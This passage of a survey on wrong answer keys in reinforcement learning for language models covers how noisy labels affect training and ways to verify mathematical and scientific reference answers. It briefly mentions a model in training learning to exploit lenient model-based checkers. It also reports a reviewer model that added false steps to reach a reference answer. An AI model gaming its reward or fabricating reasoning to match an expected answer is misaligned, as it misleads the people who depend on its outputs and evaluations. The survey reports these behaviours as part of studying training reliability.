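Flipped rewards are also a poor approximation of wrong keys, because flipping gives every incorrect answer the same reward and so doesn't lead the model to any one of them. The starting score of 4.82% is so low for this model that much of the improvement probably came from learning the required answer format. The tolerance doesn't hold for every model either. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, even though $J$ was still 0.4.

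### Wrong answers that are really wrong

Zhu and Kang re-examined the answers labeled incorrect that Shao and colleagues had used. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had written them for problems in DeepScaleR, a mathematics dataset. Eight of the first 20 that Zhu and Kang read were correct. Some of the original keys were incomplete, and in other cases the checking program had treated equal expressions as different.

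They then had OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem. A program and a GPT-5 judge compared the supposedly incorrect answers with these lists, and the researchers read samples of the judge's decisions until a sample of 100 contained no mistakes. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong keys. The process may have missed some correct answers, because if only 16.4% were correct, there would be about a 1% chance of finding eight correct answers among 20. Any correct answers that remained would make wrong keys look less harmful than they are.

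Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems with GRPO, using sixteen attempts per question. The model scored lower than one trained with correct keys, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME problems and 8.5 on AMC problems. It did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in a box, and on some tests it did up to 5.6 points worse. The earlier gains from "incorrect" answers therefore probably came from learning the format and from the correct answers mixed in.

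Training with wrong keys also narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. With one attempt per problem, it scored higher than before training. But with several attempts per problem and only one success needed, it scored up to 6.1 points lower than before training. Because of the confirmation bias loop, it earned 149% more reward on average during training than the correct-key model. Its responses were also shorter, averaging 932 tokens on AIME problems, compared with 1,343 for the correct-key model.

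As the share of wrong keys rose from 10% to 100%, the average loss grew from 1.5 points to 9.8. The loss at 10% is weak evidence by itself, because two runs with the same correct keys differed by about a point on hard problems in Wilson and colleagues' experiments. The steady decline as more keys were wrong is more convincing. These results suggest a loss of a point or two for a typical mathematics dataset at the error rates of 5% to 15% found in forum answers and filtered model answers, even if every wrong key matched one of the model's own mistakes.

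Random answer keys did much more damage than keys taken from the model's own mistakes. When Zhu and Kang replaced the keys with random ones, such as a whole number between 1 and 1,000, the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below its score before training. This is surprising because most random keys should be inactive and only waste the question. One possible reason is that GRPO gives extra weight to rare matches. When one attempt in sixteen happens to hit the random number, GRPO strongly reinforces whatever that attempt did and discourages the other fifteen, including any that were correct.

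They also tested five algorithms that might cope better than plain GRPO, with half of the keys wrong. Some change the clipping, some drop questions on which all attempts earn the same reward, and some correct biases in the update. None beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on all the benchmarks, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO with correct keys. One of them, PGFC, adjusts the rewards for a known error rate, but it failed even though the researchers gave it the true rate. According to the theory, it failed because a correction for random errors can restore the strength of the whole signal but can't identify which questions have the wrong key.

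### Human errors in database queries

Zhu and Kang's second dataset, BIRD, contains errors that people made by accident. It pairs questions about databases with reference queries in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data. One researcher proposed corrections for a random sample of 600 training examples, and a second checked them. They corrected 372 of the examples, or 62%.

They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original examples and on the corrected ones. A model earned a reward if its query returned the same result as the reference query. On a test set that others had already corrected, the models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected ones. PGFC didn't reliably help here either.

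This is the strongest evidence that ordinary human mistakes can harm RLVR, and it involves much larger models than most of the mathematics experiments. But the 62% error rate is several times higher than any found for mathematics answers. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the loss came from misleading answer keys and how much from having fewer useful examples. Training on only the 228 sound examples from the original 600 would have shown this.

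### Mistakes within and beyond the model's reach

Yang and colleagues compared active and inactive noise. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems and replaced between 10% and 90% of the keys. For inactive noise they used strings that the model was unlikely to write, and for active noise they used a wrong answer that the model had just produced. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests, with and without a method for correcting keys during training. Before this training, the model scored 24.8.

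| Share of wrong keys | Inactive | Inactive, with correction | Active | Active, with correction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

Without correction, active noise led to worse results than inactive noise at every noise rate. At 90%, the model trained with active noise ended below its starting score, while the model trained with inactive noise was still more than 11 points above it. At middle rates, the gap was small in mathematics but larger on three tests of science and general knowledge. With half of the keys wrong, the average score on those three tests was 57.2 for inactive noise and 49.1 for active noise.

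The table has no run with entirely correct keys, so it doesn't show how much the score falls as errors rise from zero to 10% of keys. The inactive results are also hard to explain by wasted questions alone. In another experiment, the model scored 40.5 with 2,000 correct keys out of 4,000, but in the first row of the table it scored 44.5 with only 720 correct keys. The share of useful questions in each batch may matter more than their total number, or the scores may vary a lot between runs.

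Yang and colleagues' active noise is also harsher than a wrong answer stored in a dataset, because their wrong keys changed to match the model's latest mistakes. A stored key stays the same even if the model stops making the mistake it matches.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, used fixed keys. To make each wrong key, they sampled 96 responses to the question and took the most common answer that the verifier had rejected. With up to 30% of 2,048 keys replaced, most models did about as well as with correct keys. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with 70% replaced. Llama models got worse when 50% or more were replaced, as did a Qwen model on algorithmic puzzles about graphs.

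This result looks more reassuring than Zhu and Kang's, although both experiments used the model's own mistakes. One difference is that the verifier decided which answers counted as wrong. When a key is incomplete or mistaken, the most common rejected answer may well be right, so some of the replacement keys could have been correct. Zhu and Kang found this problem in one answer in six. Rahman and colleagues also kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in at least one of sixteen attempts, so it was capable of producing the true answer to every question.

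Qwen may also need very few correct keys in mathematics. When Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on just eight problems, its MATH-500 score rose by 29.7 points, and training on 2,048 problems had done no better at that stage. A model like this mostly seems to learn to use abilities it already has. If eight correct keys are enough for that, the roughly 600 left after replacing 70% of 2,048 with wrong ones should be plenty.

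By contrast, Llama 3.2 3B received almost the same reward during training however many mathematics keys were wrong, which suggests that it learned wrong answers as easily as right ones. After further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuning on reasoning traces, the base version improved in RLVR even with 70% of the keys wrong. Fine-tuning on the traces without the extra pretraining wasn't enough. Tolerance of wrong keys therefore depends heavily on what a model has learned before RLVR begins.

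### Correcting keys during training

The correction method in Yang and colleagues' table, online label refinement, relies on a pattern they found in the early stages of training. As the model improves on questions with correct keys, it also improves on questions with wrong ones, because the skills carry over. With half of the keys wrong, the model's most common answer was soon right on more than 60% of both kinds of question. Progress then stalled, and accuracy on the questions with wrong keys fell behind.

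After the first few passes through the data, the method replaces a question's key with its most common answer if that answer has become more common over time and was the leading answer in most earlier passes. In a run with 50% active noise, more than 90% of the answers it chose were correct. Dropping either condition made the choices about 20% less accurate.

The method raised mathematics scores by an average of 3.6 points with inactive noise and 3.9 points with active noise, but the gains ranged from 0.4 to 8.8 points. With 90% active noise, it only brought the model back to about its starting level. Training on the examples with the lowest loss, a common remedy in image and text classification, cut the score from 35.5 to 18.1 with 50% active noise. In RLVR, a low loss often means that every attempt earned the same reward, so this selection keeps the questions the model learns least from.

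Online label refinement can also go wrong. If the model grows more confident in a mistake, the method may overwrite a correct key with it. If training on a wrong key has already made that key's answer the model's most common one, the method will detect no conflict and leave the key unchanged.

*DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system in which the corrections are permanent. Between rounds of training, a program writes the accepted changes into a new version of the dataset and keeps a list of them. Without that list, nobody could tell which textbook answers had been replaced with answers from the model in training.

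### Reconciling the findings

In an October 2026 survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi argue that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. On this view, the findings of Lv and colleagues don't contradict those of Zhu and Kang, because flipped rewards and wrong keys are different kinds of error.

| Kind of error | Usual effect on training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards flipped at random | Slower learning, sometimes a lower final score | 72.0% instead of 75.9% with 40% flipped (Lv and colleagues) |
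| Keys that contain the model's own mistakes | A loss that grows with the share of wrong keys | 1.5 points at 10% wrong, 9.8 at 100% (Zhu and Kang) |
| An error that one trick can trigger on any question | Progress stops or accuracy collapses | 0.6% instead of 85.6% (Egashira and colleagues) |

Random errors aren't always mild, however. The survey cites one study in which they lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. In another, flipping every reward in up to 15% of groups lowered the best result by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual rewards led to a drop of 3.0 to 4.7 points. The advantage formula may explain the difference. If all sixteen attempts are correct, flipping every reward leaves all the advantages at zero, but flipping one gives that correct attempt an advantage of −3.87.

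Repetition may explain some of the remaining differences. Wilson and colleagues found that scattered errors largely cancel out, but their training runs covered less than a quarter of their dataset, and they warn that errors could build up when a model sees the same questions again. Zhu and Kang trained on their mathematics data three times and on their database examples ten times. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because Rahman and colleagues' Qwen models went through 2,048 questions about 15 times and still coped with many wrong answer keys.

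The survey's conclusions come from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Several of the main results come from a single run. Qwen also appears to be familiar with MATH-500, and a model that has seen a test can improve on it for reasons unrelated to the keys. These results are therefore a weak guide to how wrong keys in biology or law would affect a different model.

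### What the source of a key might change

None of these experiments compared answer keys from the web, a model and a textbook, so any prediction about the three sources is inferred from the effects of different kinds of error.

Wrong answers from a model similar to the one in training are probably the most likely to be active, because similar models tend to make similar mistakes. Choosing the label by majority vote should increase the risk, since a wrong answer can win only if the labelling model gives it often. Labelling with another company's model may not help much. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of nine leading models used as judges, whose errors overlapped so much that the nine models together were worth only about two independent votes.

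Wilson and colleagues report a result that complicates this prediction. They compared labels that a model produced by voting on its own current attempts with labels that its untrained version had produced the same way. The current labels were 35% correct and the older ones 33%, yet the current labels delivered 98% of the correct update and the older ones only 63%. Closeness to the model in training was an advantage here, probably because the older labels repeated mistakes that the model had since stopped making, and so penalised many correct attempts. Stored answer keys have the same limitation, since they don't change as the model learns.

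Many textbook errors should be inactive, because the model being trained is unlikely to write an answer that matches a misprint or an answer attached to the wrong exercise. Such an error mostly wastes a question. But the model can easily match a wrong letter in a multiple-choice key by guessing, and if another model rewrites the textbook answers, it can add its own mistakes. Software can also make the same error throughout a book. If a program regularly lost minus signs, the model being trained could earn rewards on many questions by leaving them out. Wilson and colleagues' experiment with a shared rule suggests that this would be worse than the same number of unrelated misprints.

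Web errors are harder to classify. People on forums make many of the same mistakes as models, such as stopping a calculation one step early, and models may have learned some of these mistakes from the same pages. Wrong answers in AI-written replies should have the same effect as other model-generated errors. But if a question was copied with the wrong reply, the error would usually be as harmless as a misprint.

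Filtering by difficulty should widen the gap between sources. For General-Reasoner, Ma and colleagues dropped questions on which no attempt matched the key. This kind of filter removes most of the wrong keys that models rarely match but leaves those they match more often. A filtered textbook dataset might therefore lose most of its misprints, while a filtered model-generated dataset would keep many of its errors.

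The source with the fewest wrong answers may therefore not do the least harm. In Yang and colleagues' runs, 10% active noise gave a score of 38.2 and 30% inactive noise gave 38.7. Developers who have found wrong answers in a dataset could check which kind they have by sampling attempts from the model they plan to train and counting how often the attempts match those answers.

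## Checking mathematical answers

Developers can check the reference answers to mathematics problems so that they can correct wrong ones or leave them out of training. The methods range from comparing a stored answer with a model's attempts to proving it in a formal language. Many of these checks only show that two answers agree, and both may be wrong.

### Matching programs

Most checks begin with a verifier, a matching program that compares answers by fixed rules. It usually looks for the final answer in a box at the end of the response, and it removes details such as spaces and formatting commands before comparing. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four such programs. One accepts identical text first, then numbers that differ by no more than 0.01%, and passes any remaining answers to algebra software. This program failed to read any of the unreduced fractions in the tests,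 such as 12/36 in place of 1/3, so it returned no verdict on them.

Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that couldn't change their meaning, so a checking program should have accepted all of them. The programs tested accepted between 53.8% and 95.2%. Two of the programs were the Math-Verify library under different settings, and they disagreed on about half of the cases. Under the library's default setting, 93% of the failures came from spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after a correct answer.

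These rates depend on the rewrites that Xin chose. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular programs on real responses to questions from four training datasets, using GPT-4o to decide which responses matched the reference. Each program was right more than 99% of the time when it accepted an answer. But the programs recognised only 86% of the matching answers on average, and as few as 78% in a harder dataset. They can fail to match 3 hours with 180 minutes, or an angle of 0.5π with one of 90°. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers.

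The audit of 226,000 rejected responses that Gupta and Joshi cite comes from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025). A small DeepSeek model wrote four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems. Two language models then compared the reference answers with the responses that a matching program had rejected. Both models accepted 87,000 of these responses, or 38.5%. The researchers read 200 of the accepted responses and found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of rejected responses, not of correct ones. It also doesn't show whether the reference answers were correct, because the two models only checked for a match.

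False rejections can make a sound answer key look bad. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong, and a perfect solver attempts every question. A program that recognises 86% of matches will report about 157 mismatches, of which 20 are wrong reference answers and 137 are correct ones. Only one in eight of the flagged answers would be wrong, so a developer who deleted all 157 would mostly discard good questions.

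Programs can also be too lenient. Xin's three-stage program accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, because the error was within its 0.01% tolerance. It rejected every such answer when the reference was smaller. The other three programs accepted no off-by-one answers. These errors are common in counting problems, where the answers are often large.

One remedy is to run the program first and send only its rejections to a language model. In a training experiment by Huang and colleagues, this raised the average score from 55.0 to 57.3 and took 25.7% more time. But language models tend to accept answers too readily, and a model in training can learn to exploit this. Huang and colleagues found that a checker's accuracy on a fixed set of responses was a poor predictor of how reliable it remained when used to give rewards.

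### Majority vote

A majority vote needs no reference answer, so developers can use it to create a label or to question an existing one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separately analyses two ways the vote can go wrong. A small sample may by chance favour an answer that the model doesn't usually give, or the model's usual answer may be wrong. Taking more samples helps only with the first problem.

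Suppose a question has two possible answers and each attempt is right 60% of the time. The majority of 15 attempts is then right 79% of the time, and the majority of 101 attempts about 98% of the time. If each attempt is right only 40% of the time, the figures are 21% and 2%, even though the larger vote still looks more trustworthy.

When a question has many possible answers, the correct one can win with far less than half of the votes, as long as the wrong attempts disagree with each other. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives an example with 20 responses, eight of them correct, from which nine are drawn at random to vote. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if all 12 wrong responses give the same answer, and 97.8% of the time if they all give different answers. Agreement is therefore good evidence when mistakes would lead to different answers, as slips in a long calculation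 usually do, but poor evidence when a question is easy to misread in one particular way.

Wrong majorities are much more common on hard problems. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) used models of one to four billion parameters. According to Gupta and Joshi, the majority in that study was wrong 25.85% of the time on MATH-500 and 73.33% of the time on AIME 2024, or on 22 of its 30 competition problems. Stronger models do better. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), three open reasoning models voted on 150 recent competition questions with 16 attempts each, and the majority was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the correct answer was among the 16 attempts in only 43% of cases, so no method of choosing between the attempts could have fixed the rest.

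Some developers train a model using the most common of its own answers as the label. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempted the AIME 2024 problems many times, and training rewarded the attempts that matched the label. At the start, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. This can happen because most wrong attempts don't match the label, even when the label is wrong. Suppose the true answer is 12, and of 20 attempts, two give 30, one gives 12, and the other 17 all give different wrong answers. The label is then 30, so the reward is wrong for three attempts, but the other 17 correctly get no reward.

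| Attempts | Reward with the voted label, 30 | Reward with the true answer, 12 | Is the reward right? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Two that give 30 | 1 | 0 | No |
| One that gives 12 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 17 other wrong answers | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The label is wrong, but 17 of the 20 rewards (85%) are right. That percentage overstates how useful the vote is, because the only attempts rewarded on this question are wrong. Across all the problems, the model's score still rose from 12.9 to 40.2. Accurate rewards may not fully explain the gain, since the same model also improved on another test when its rewards did not depend on its answers.

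Longer training on such labels tends to lower scores eventually. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that scores rose and then fell with every method that rewards a model using only its own outputs. These methods reinforce the model's existing tendencies. According to Gupta and Joshi, even the most stable settings collapsed by roughly 1,000 steps. In one run with majority votes, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the model's reward kept rising. Training on small sets of questions avoided the collapse, which fits the good result on AIME's 30 problems.

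Average accuracy can hide losses on individual problems. Gupta and Joshi report in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that three models together lost 21.6% of problems and newly learned only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose. Presumably the average did not fall because the models became more consistent on problems where the correct answer was already the most common.

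### Models as reviewers

A developer can ask a model to read a worked solution and find the first wrong step, instead of comparing final answers. This could catch correct answers reached through bad reasoning, which matching and voting both miss.

In 2025, models were not good at checking mathematical answers. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave six models solutions known to contain a mistake, with and without a correct reference solution. The table shows how often four of the models identified the step containing the first mistake.

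| Reviewer | School problems, no reference | School problems, with reference | Harder problems, no reference | Harder problems, with reference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 63.6% | 39.3% | 43.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9% | 62.4% | 24.1% | 39.5% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9% | 64.1% | 42.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0% | 30.4% | 21.9% | 28.5% |

Guessing at random would have found 18% of the mistakes in the school problems and 10% in the harder ones. Finding the exact step is a stricter test than deciding whether a solution is wrong, so these figures overstate how often a bad solution would get through. The Qwen model was good at solving the problems, but when it tried to correct a solution, it often left the mistake in place and added false steps later to reach the reference answer. In general, whether a model could solve a problem had little to do with whether it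 found the mistake.

The task was difficult partly because a reference solution may use a different method from the student's. Most models did better when they first rewrote the reference to follow the student's method, and Llama 3.1 405B's score rose from 39.5% to 47.9% on the harder problems.

Tang and colleagues found a related failure when a Qwen model reviewed solutions without a reference and approved flawed solutions. They had it study a correct solution before each review, kept the reviews that led to a valid correction, and fine-tuned the model on them. Its average score for finding errors then rose from 37.8 to 45.0, although it no longer saw a reference solution. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 58.9.

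This kind of review assumes that the reference answer is correct. A reviewer that relies on a wrong reference will look for faults in a sound solution, so it is better suited to checking reasoning traces than to checking the reference answers.

Newer models are considerably better. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on 200 proofs, half of them flawed, and counted a success only if the model judged every step correctly. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 71.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol on 75.3%, Claude Fable 5.1 on 78.3% and Claude Opus 5 on 80.3%. On a separate collection of olympiad proofs, the models only had to decide whether each proof was fully correct, and their accuracy, averaged over correct and incorrect proofs, was 81–85%.

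All four models misjudged the same 26 proofs. If their mistakes had been independent, all four would have been wrong together on fewer than one proof in 200, so asking a second or third model adds less protection than one would expect from the individual scores. However, some of the 26 may be errors in the labels. The labels came from Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and a step can fail in Lean even though the mathematics is sound. Claude Opus 5 reviewed samples from the two most common kinds of supposed mathematical error and found nothing wrong with 43% of the steps.

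### Substitution and programs

Some answers are easy to test by calculation. If a key lists only 3 as a solution of $x^2-5x+6=0$, substituting it gives 9 − 15 + 6 = 0, so 3 is a solution. But substitution doesn't show that the key is complete, and this one omits the other solution, 2.

Numerical checks also work for formulas. If two expressions give different values at the same point, they aren't equal. Agreement at a few points is generally weaker evidence, but for polynomials it can be proof. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ can agree at no more than $d$ points, so agreement at $d+1$ points proves equality if the arithmetic is exact.

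Other problems need their own checking programs. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate program for each of many false statements in algebra and number theory. Each program tests whether a proposed counterexample disproves the statement. One of the researchers independently judged 177 proposals, 101 of which the programs had accepted, and found no errors caused by the programs. If the 177 were a random sample, the programs' error rate would be below 1.7% at 95% confidence. Counterexamples suit this method because checking one is usually much easier than finding it.

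For ordinary competition problems, a model can write a program that computes the answer from scratch. Ma and Zhang had each model write eight such programs per question and replaced the majority answer if enough of the programs agreed on a different one. When they required five programs to agree, this corrected 2.81 wrong majority answers per 100 questions but replaced 0.67 correct ones with wrong answers. When they required six, it corrected 2.59 and replaced no correct ones. Eight further attempts in ordinary reasoning hardly ever changed the majority answer, which suggests that writing code is a more independent check than repeating the reasoning. About 22 in every 100 majority answers were wrong to begin with, so the programs fixed only about an eighth of them.

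Majority voting can also give more weight to answers that a program confirms. Liao and colleagues used a small model to turn each attempt's calculations into Python code, then ran the code. In their best setting, an attempt whose answer matched the code's output counted as five votes. If six attempts give 30 and two give 12, but the code confirms only the attempts that gave 12, then 12 wins by ten votes to six. Training on the answers chosen this way beat training on plain majority-vote answers in all 15 comparisons, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.8 to 20.8.

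The check was poor. It judged 73–75% of attempts correctly, but Gupta and Joshi report that only 25–39% of the attempts it confirmed were right. It could still help because, on hard problems, an even smaller share of all attempts may be right. Giving confirmed attempts extra votes worked better than discarding every unconfirmed one.

A program that runs without errors may still solve the wrong problem. In the cookie problem, a model that misread the question would write code to divide 28 by 14, and the code would print 2. Programs are good at catching mistakes in arithmetic and algebra, but a misreading usually carries over into the code.

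### Proofs in Lean

A proof in Lean gives the strongest guarantee. First, someone, usually a model, translates the question and its proposed answer into a precise Lean statement. Next, a model writes a proof of that statement. Finally, Lean's kernel, a small program, checks whether every step follows from the rules of logic and results already proved. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement is true, apart from the remote possibility of a kernel bug or a hidden extra assumption.

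Lean's kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original question. If a model translates the cookie problem as "28 divided by 14 is 2", Lean will certify it, and the wrong key will pass with a valid proof. An incomplete key can also pass, as with the olympiad problem whose key omitted the pair (9,2). A translation might state only that the four listed pairs work, which is true. To catch the omission, it must also state that no other pairs work, which is false, so the proof will fail.

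Contradictory questions are another problem, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. If the GSM8K problem with ten stalls that later become twenty were translated literally, Lean would accept a proof of any answer. Lean's conventions can also mislead a translator. Lean drops the remainder when it divides whole numbers, so 7/2 is 3 unless the translator specifies fractions.

Such faults occur even in collections prepared by specialists. Gupta and Joshi describe *Faults in our formal benchmarking* (2026), in which Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman audited five sets of Lean problems and reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were vacuously true and others that nobody could prove. The audit confirmed 398 of the findings by machine, so the total isn't a count of proven errors.

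A failed Lean proof is much weaker evidence that an answer is wrong than a successful one is that it is right. For the LeanPRM dataset, a model wrote each proof in ordinary language and in Lean side by side. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 47 proofs from an early version of the data that had failed in Lean and were labeled "incorrect", and it found no mistake in 20 of them. Many of the failures were formal, such as applying a rewriting rule in the wrong direction. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then removed the proofs whose first failure was of this kind. A developer who rejected every answer without a Lean proof would lose many correct ones.

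*JURY-RL* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes the model's majority answer and uses a Lean proof to decide whether to trust it. Gupta and Joshi report that this training matched training with true labels for three models. One of them averaged 35.40 over nine tests, compared with 35.56 when trained with true labels. The process of translating answers into Lean and proving them had a precision of 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it approved were wrong. Most of these errors probably came from translation, since Lean's kernel is unlikely to have caused them. The similar scores are also weak evidence that the labels were accurate, since some models learn almost as well from answer keys with many errors.

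OpenAI's recent mathematics is a larger-scale example of formal checking. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the company posted an unreleased model's work on 6 October 2026, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, and withdrew three papers the next day over a sign error. About 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026).

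For those 45%, or roughly 325 papers, a reader checking a formally proved result can focus on whether the formal statement matches the claim, because the computer checks the steps of the proof. For the other 400 or so, someone has to follow the argument line by line, and a single wrong sign can invalidate it. Lean would reject a proof in which a wrong sign broke a step, but it would accept a wrong sign in the statement if the altered statement happened to be true. Three withdrawals in 722 papers don't measure the error rate, because one day is very little time to read them.

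Research theorems are in one respect easier to check this way than the questions in a training set, because they usually start out as exact statements. A word problem about cookies must first be turned into an equation, and the wrong answer of 2 arose in that step.

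## Checking scientific answers against sources

Lean can't verify a boiling point or a drug dose, because such answers depend on measurements as well as logic. To check a scientific reference answer, a developer can reread the page it came from, look for other sources, or have someone derive the answer again. These methods are weaker than a proof. In a test on medical answers, a strong model with access to millions of passages caught only about a quarter of the errors that clinicians had marked.

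### Why science is harder to check

Even deciding whether two scientific answers match is difficult. According to Gupta and Joshi, matching programs recognise 86–93% of correct mathematical answers on average, but only 35–58% of correct answers to general science questions. These figures come from Huang and colleagues, who took the science questions from General-Reasoner's web dataset. Hugging Face's popular matching program recognised 47% of the correct science answers. Sending the answers it rejected to a language model improved reinforcement learning results by 3.6 points, compared with 2.3 points in mathematics.

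Ma and colleagues, who built that dataset, tested two checkers on 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. A matching program accepted 22.2% of them, while a model trained as a verifier accepted 78.7%. Gemini may have wrongly accepted some answers, so some of the rejections could be right. The matching program did worst on lists and free text. It could also reject a multiple-choice response for giving the text of the right option instead of its letter.

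Checking a numerical answer against a reference requires a tolerance. *PHYSICS* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,034 problems from PhD qualifying exams in physics. A numerical response counts as correct if it has equivalent units and is within 1% of the reference answer, or equals it after rounding to the same precision. One reference answer gave a capacitor's maximum voltage as 9.2 × 10³ volts, when the correct value was 9.1 × 10³. The two differ by 1.1%, so the check would have rejected a correct response. A 2% tolerance would have accepted it, but would also accept more wrong answers.

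Many answers depend on simplifying assumptions that the question may not state. A 10 kg object weighs 98 newtons if gravity is 9.8 m/s² and 100 newtons with the common approximation of 10 m/s², a difference of 2%. In a PHYSICS problem on the Doppler effect, Qwen3.5-9B identified the relativistic formula but left out the Lorentz factor, a correction for high speeds, based on a guess about the problem's textbook chapter. That factor is about 1.005 at a tenth of the speed of light and 1.15 at half the speed of light, so whether it can safely be left out depends on the speeds in the problem.

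Scientific answers can also go out of date. Astronomers had confirmed 82 moons of Saturn by the end of 2019 and 274 by March 2025. A count copied faithfully from an older textbook would now be wrong.

Other answers can be worded in more than one way. *PaperSearchQA* (2026) stores a list of synonyms for each answer so that a program can look for an exact match. This works when the answer is a substance with several names, but not when the question asks why a reaction slows down.

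### Rereading the source passage

In a source-support check, a reviewer reads the question, the stored answer and the source passage, then decides whether the passage supports the answer. The reviewer is usually a language model. For example, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the TextbookReasoning answers with access to the source passage. The check can catch copying errors and claims that a model added.

Checking an answer against its source confirms that the two match, but the source itself may be wrong. A passage may also rely on an assumption made several pages earlier, such as no air resistance. The reviewer could then accept an answer that is right in the book but wrong for the question as worded in the dataset.

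Models also misjudge whether a passage supports a claim. In *ThinknCheck* (2026), the small model GPT-4o-mini judged about 30,400 already labeled pairs of documents and claims, and its verdict differed from the label in about 6,300 of them (21%). Some of the labels may have been wrong, but a reviewer that errs anywhere near this often would flag more correct answers than incorrect ones in a typical dataset.

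Developers can also prevent some errors by limiting what a model may change. In the training tasks for *SciDocBench* (2026), a GPT model can reword questions or check whether they make sense. It can't alter fixed fields such as values and formulas, so any mistakes already in them remain.

### Looking for other sources

Other textbooks, papers or databases can expose an error in the original page. They can also reveal an outdated answer if the search finds newer sources and the checker knows their dates. But sources often copy from each other, and a passage on the right topic may concern a different case.

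*SciLENS* (2026) uses this method for science training data. It draws four models at random from a pool of twenty, and each searches for evidence on its own. The pipeline keeps a question only if all four judge the answer to be correct and the only correct one. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false answers and rejects 10% of correct ones (both rates are invented). If their mistakes were independent, 0.16% of false answers and 66% of correct ones would survive. In practice more false answers would get through, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

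*S³-R1* (2026) uses a narrower check. Gemini 2.5 Pro answers each generated question twice, once from the documents used to generate it and once from documents returned by a search. The pipeline keeps the question if the two answers share enough words. Agreement shows that a search can recover the answer, but the answer may still be false. Word overlap is also a crude measure, since "raises blood pressure" and "lowers blood pressure" share two of their three words.

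Some pipelines retrieve documents but don't use them to verify the answer. For Logics-STEM, Xu and colleagues retrieved 30 documents for each question their model had failed and wrote new questions from those documents. They accepted an answer if two attempts by a model agreed, but they gave the model only the question on the second attempt.

A limited search found no 2026 study that measured both the accuracy and the cost of verifying training answers by retrieval. The closest evidence comes from *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026), in which Huang, Dai and colleagues used model-written answers to 540 medical questions. Clinicians had marked the false statements in these answers. The researchers split the answers into claims and retrieved ten passages for each claim from a collection of 30.3 million, drawn from medical papers, textbooks and a clinical reference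 work. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then classified each claim as supported or refuted by the passages.

With the best search method, this caught 17.0% of the errors. On a smaller set that five clinicians had double-checked, it caught 25.6%, and 56.4% of the claims it refuted were false. Also counting claims with missing or conflicting evidence as errors raised the share caught to 55.8%, but more than half of the flagged claims were then false alarms.

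Checking all 27,751 claims cost $149.82, or about half a cent each, so cost wasn't the main obstacle. At that price, checking one claim for each of TextbookReasoning's 650,000 answers would cost about $3,500. GPT-5.4 caught no more errors when it used eight times as many reasoning tokens. Searching Google instead of the fixed collection lowered the share of errors caught to 15–17%.

The passages were often unsuitable. In one example the researchers give, the checker has to compare a claim that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours with a passage that recommends 5–10 mg per kilogram of body weight. The dose fits that range for adults who weigh 40 to 80 kg, so the checker must decide which adults the claim covers. The passages also had no dates, so the researchers could not study outdated evidence.

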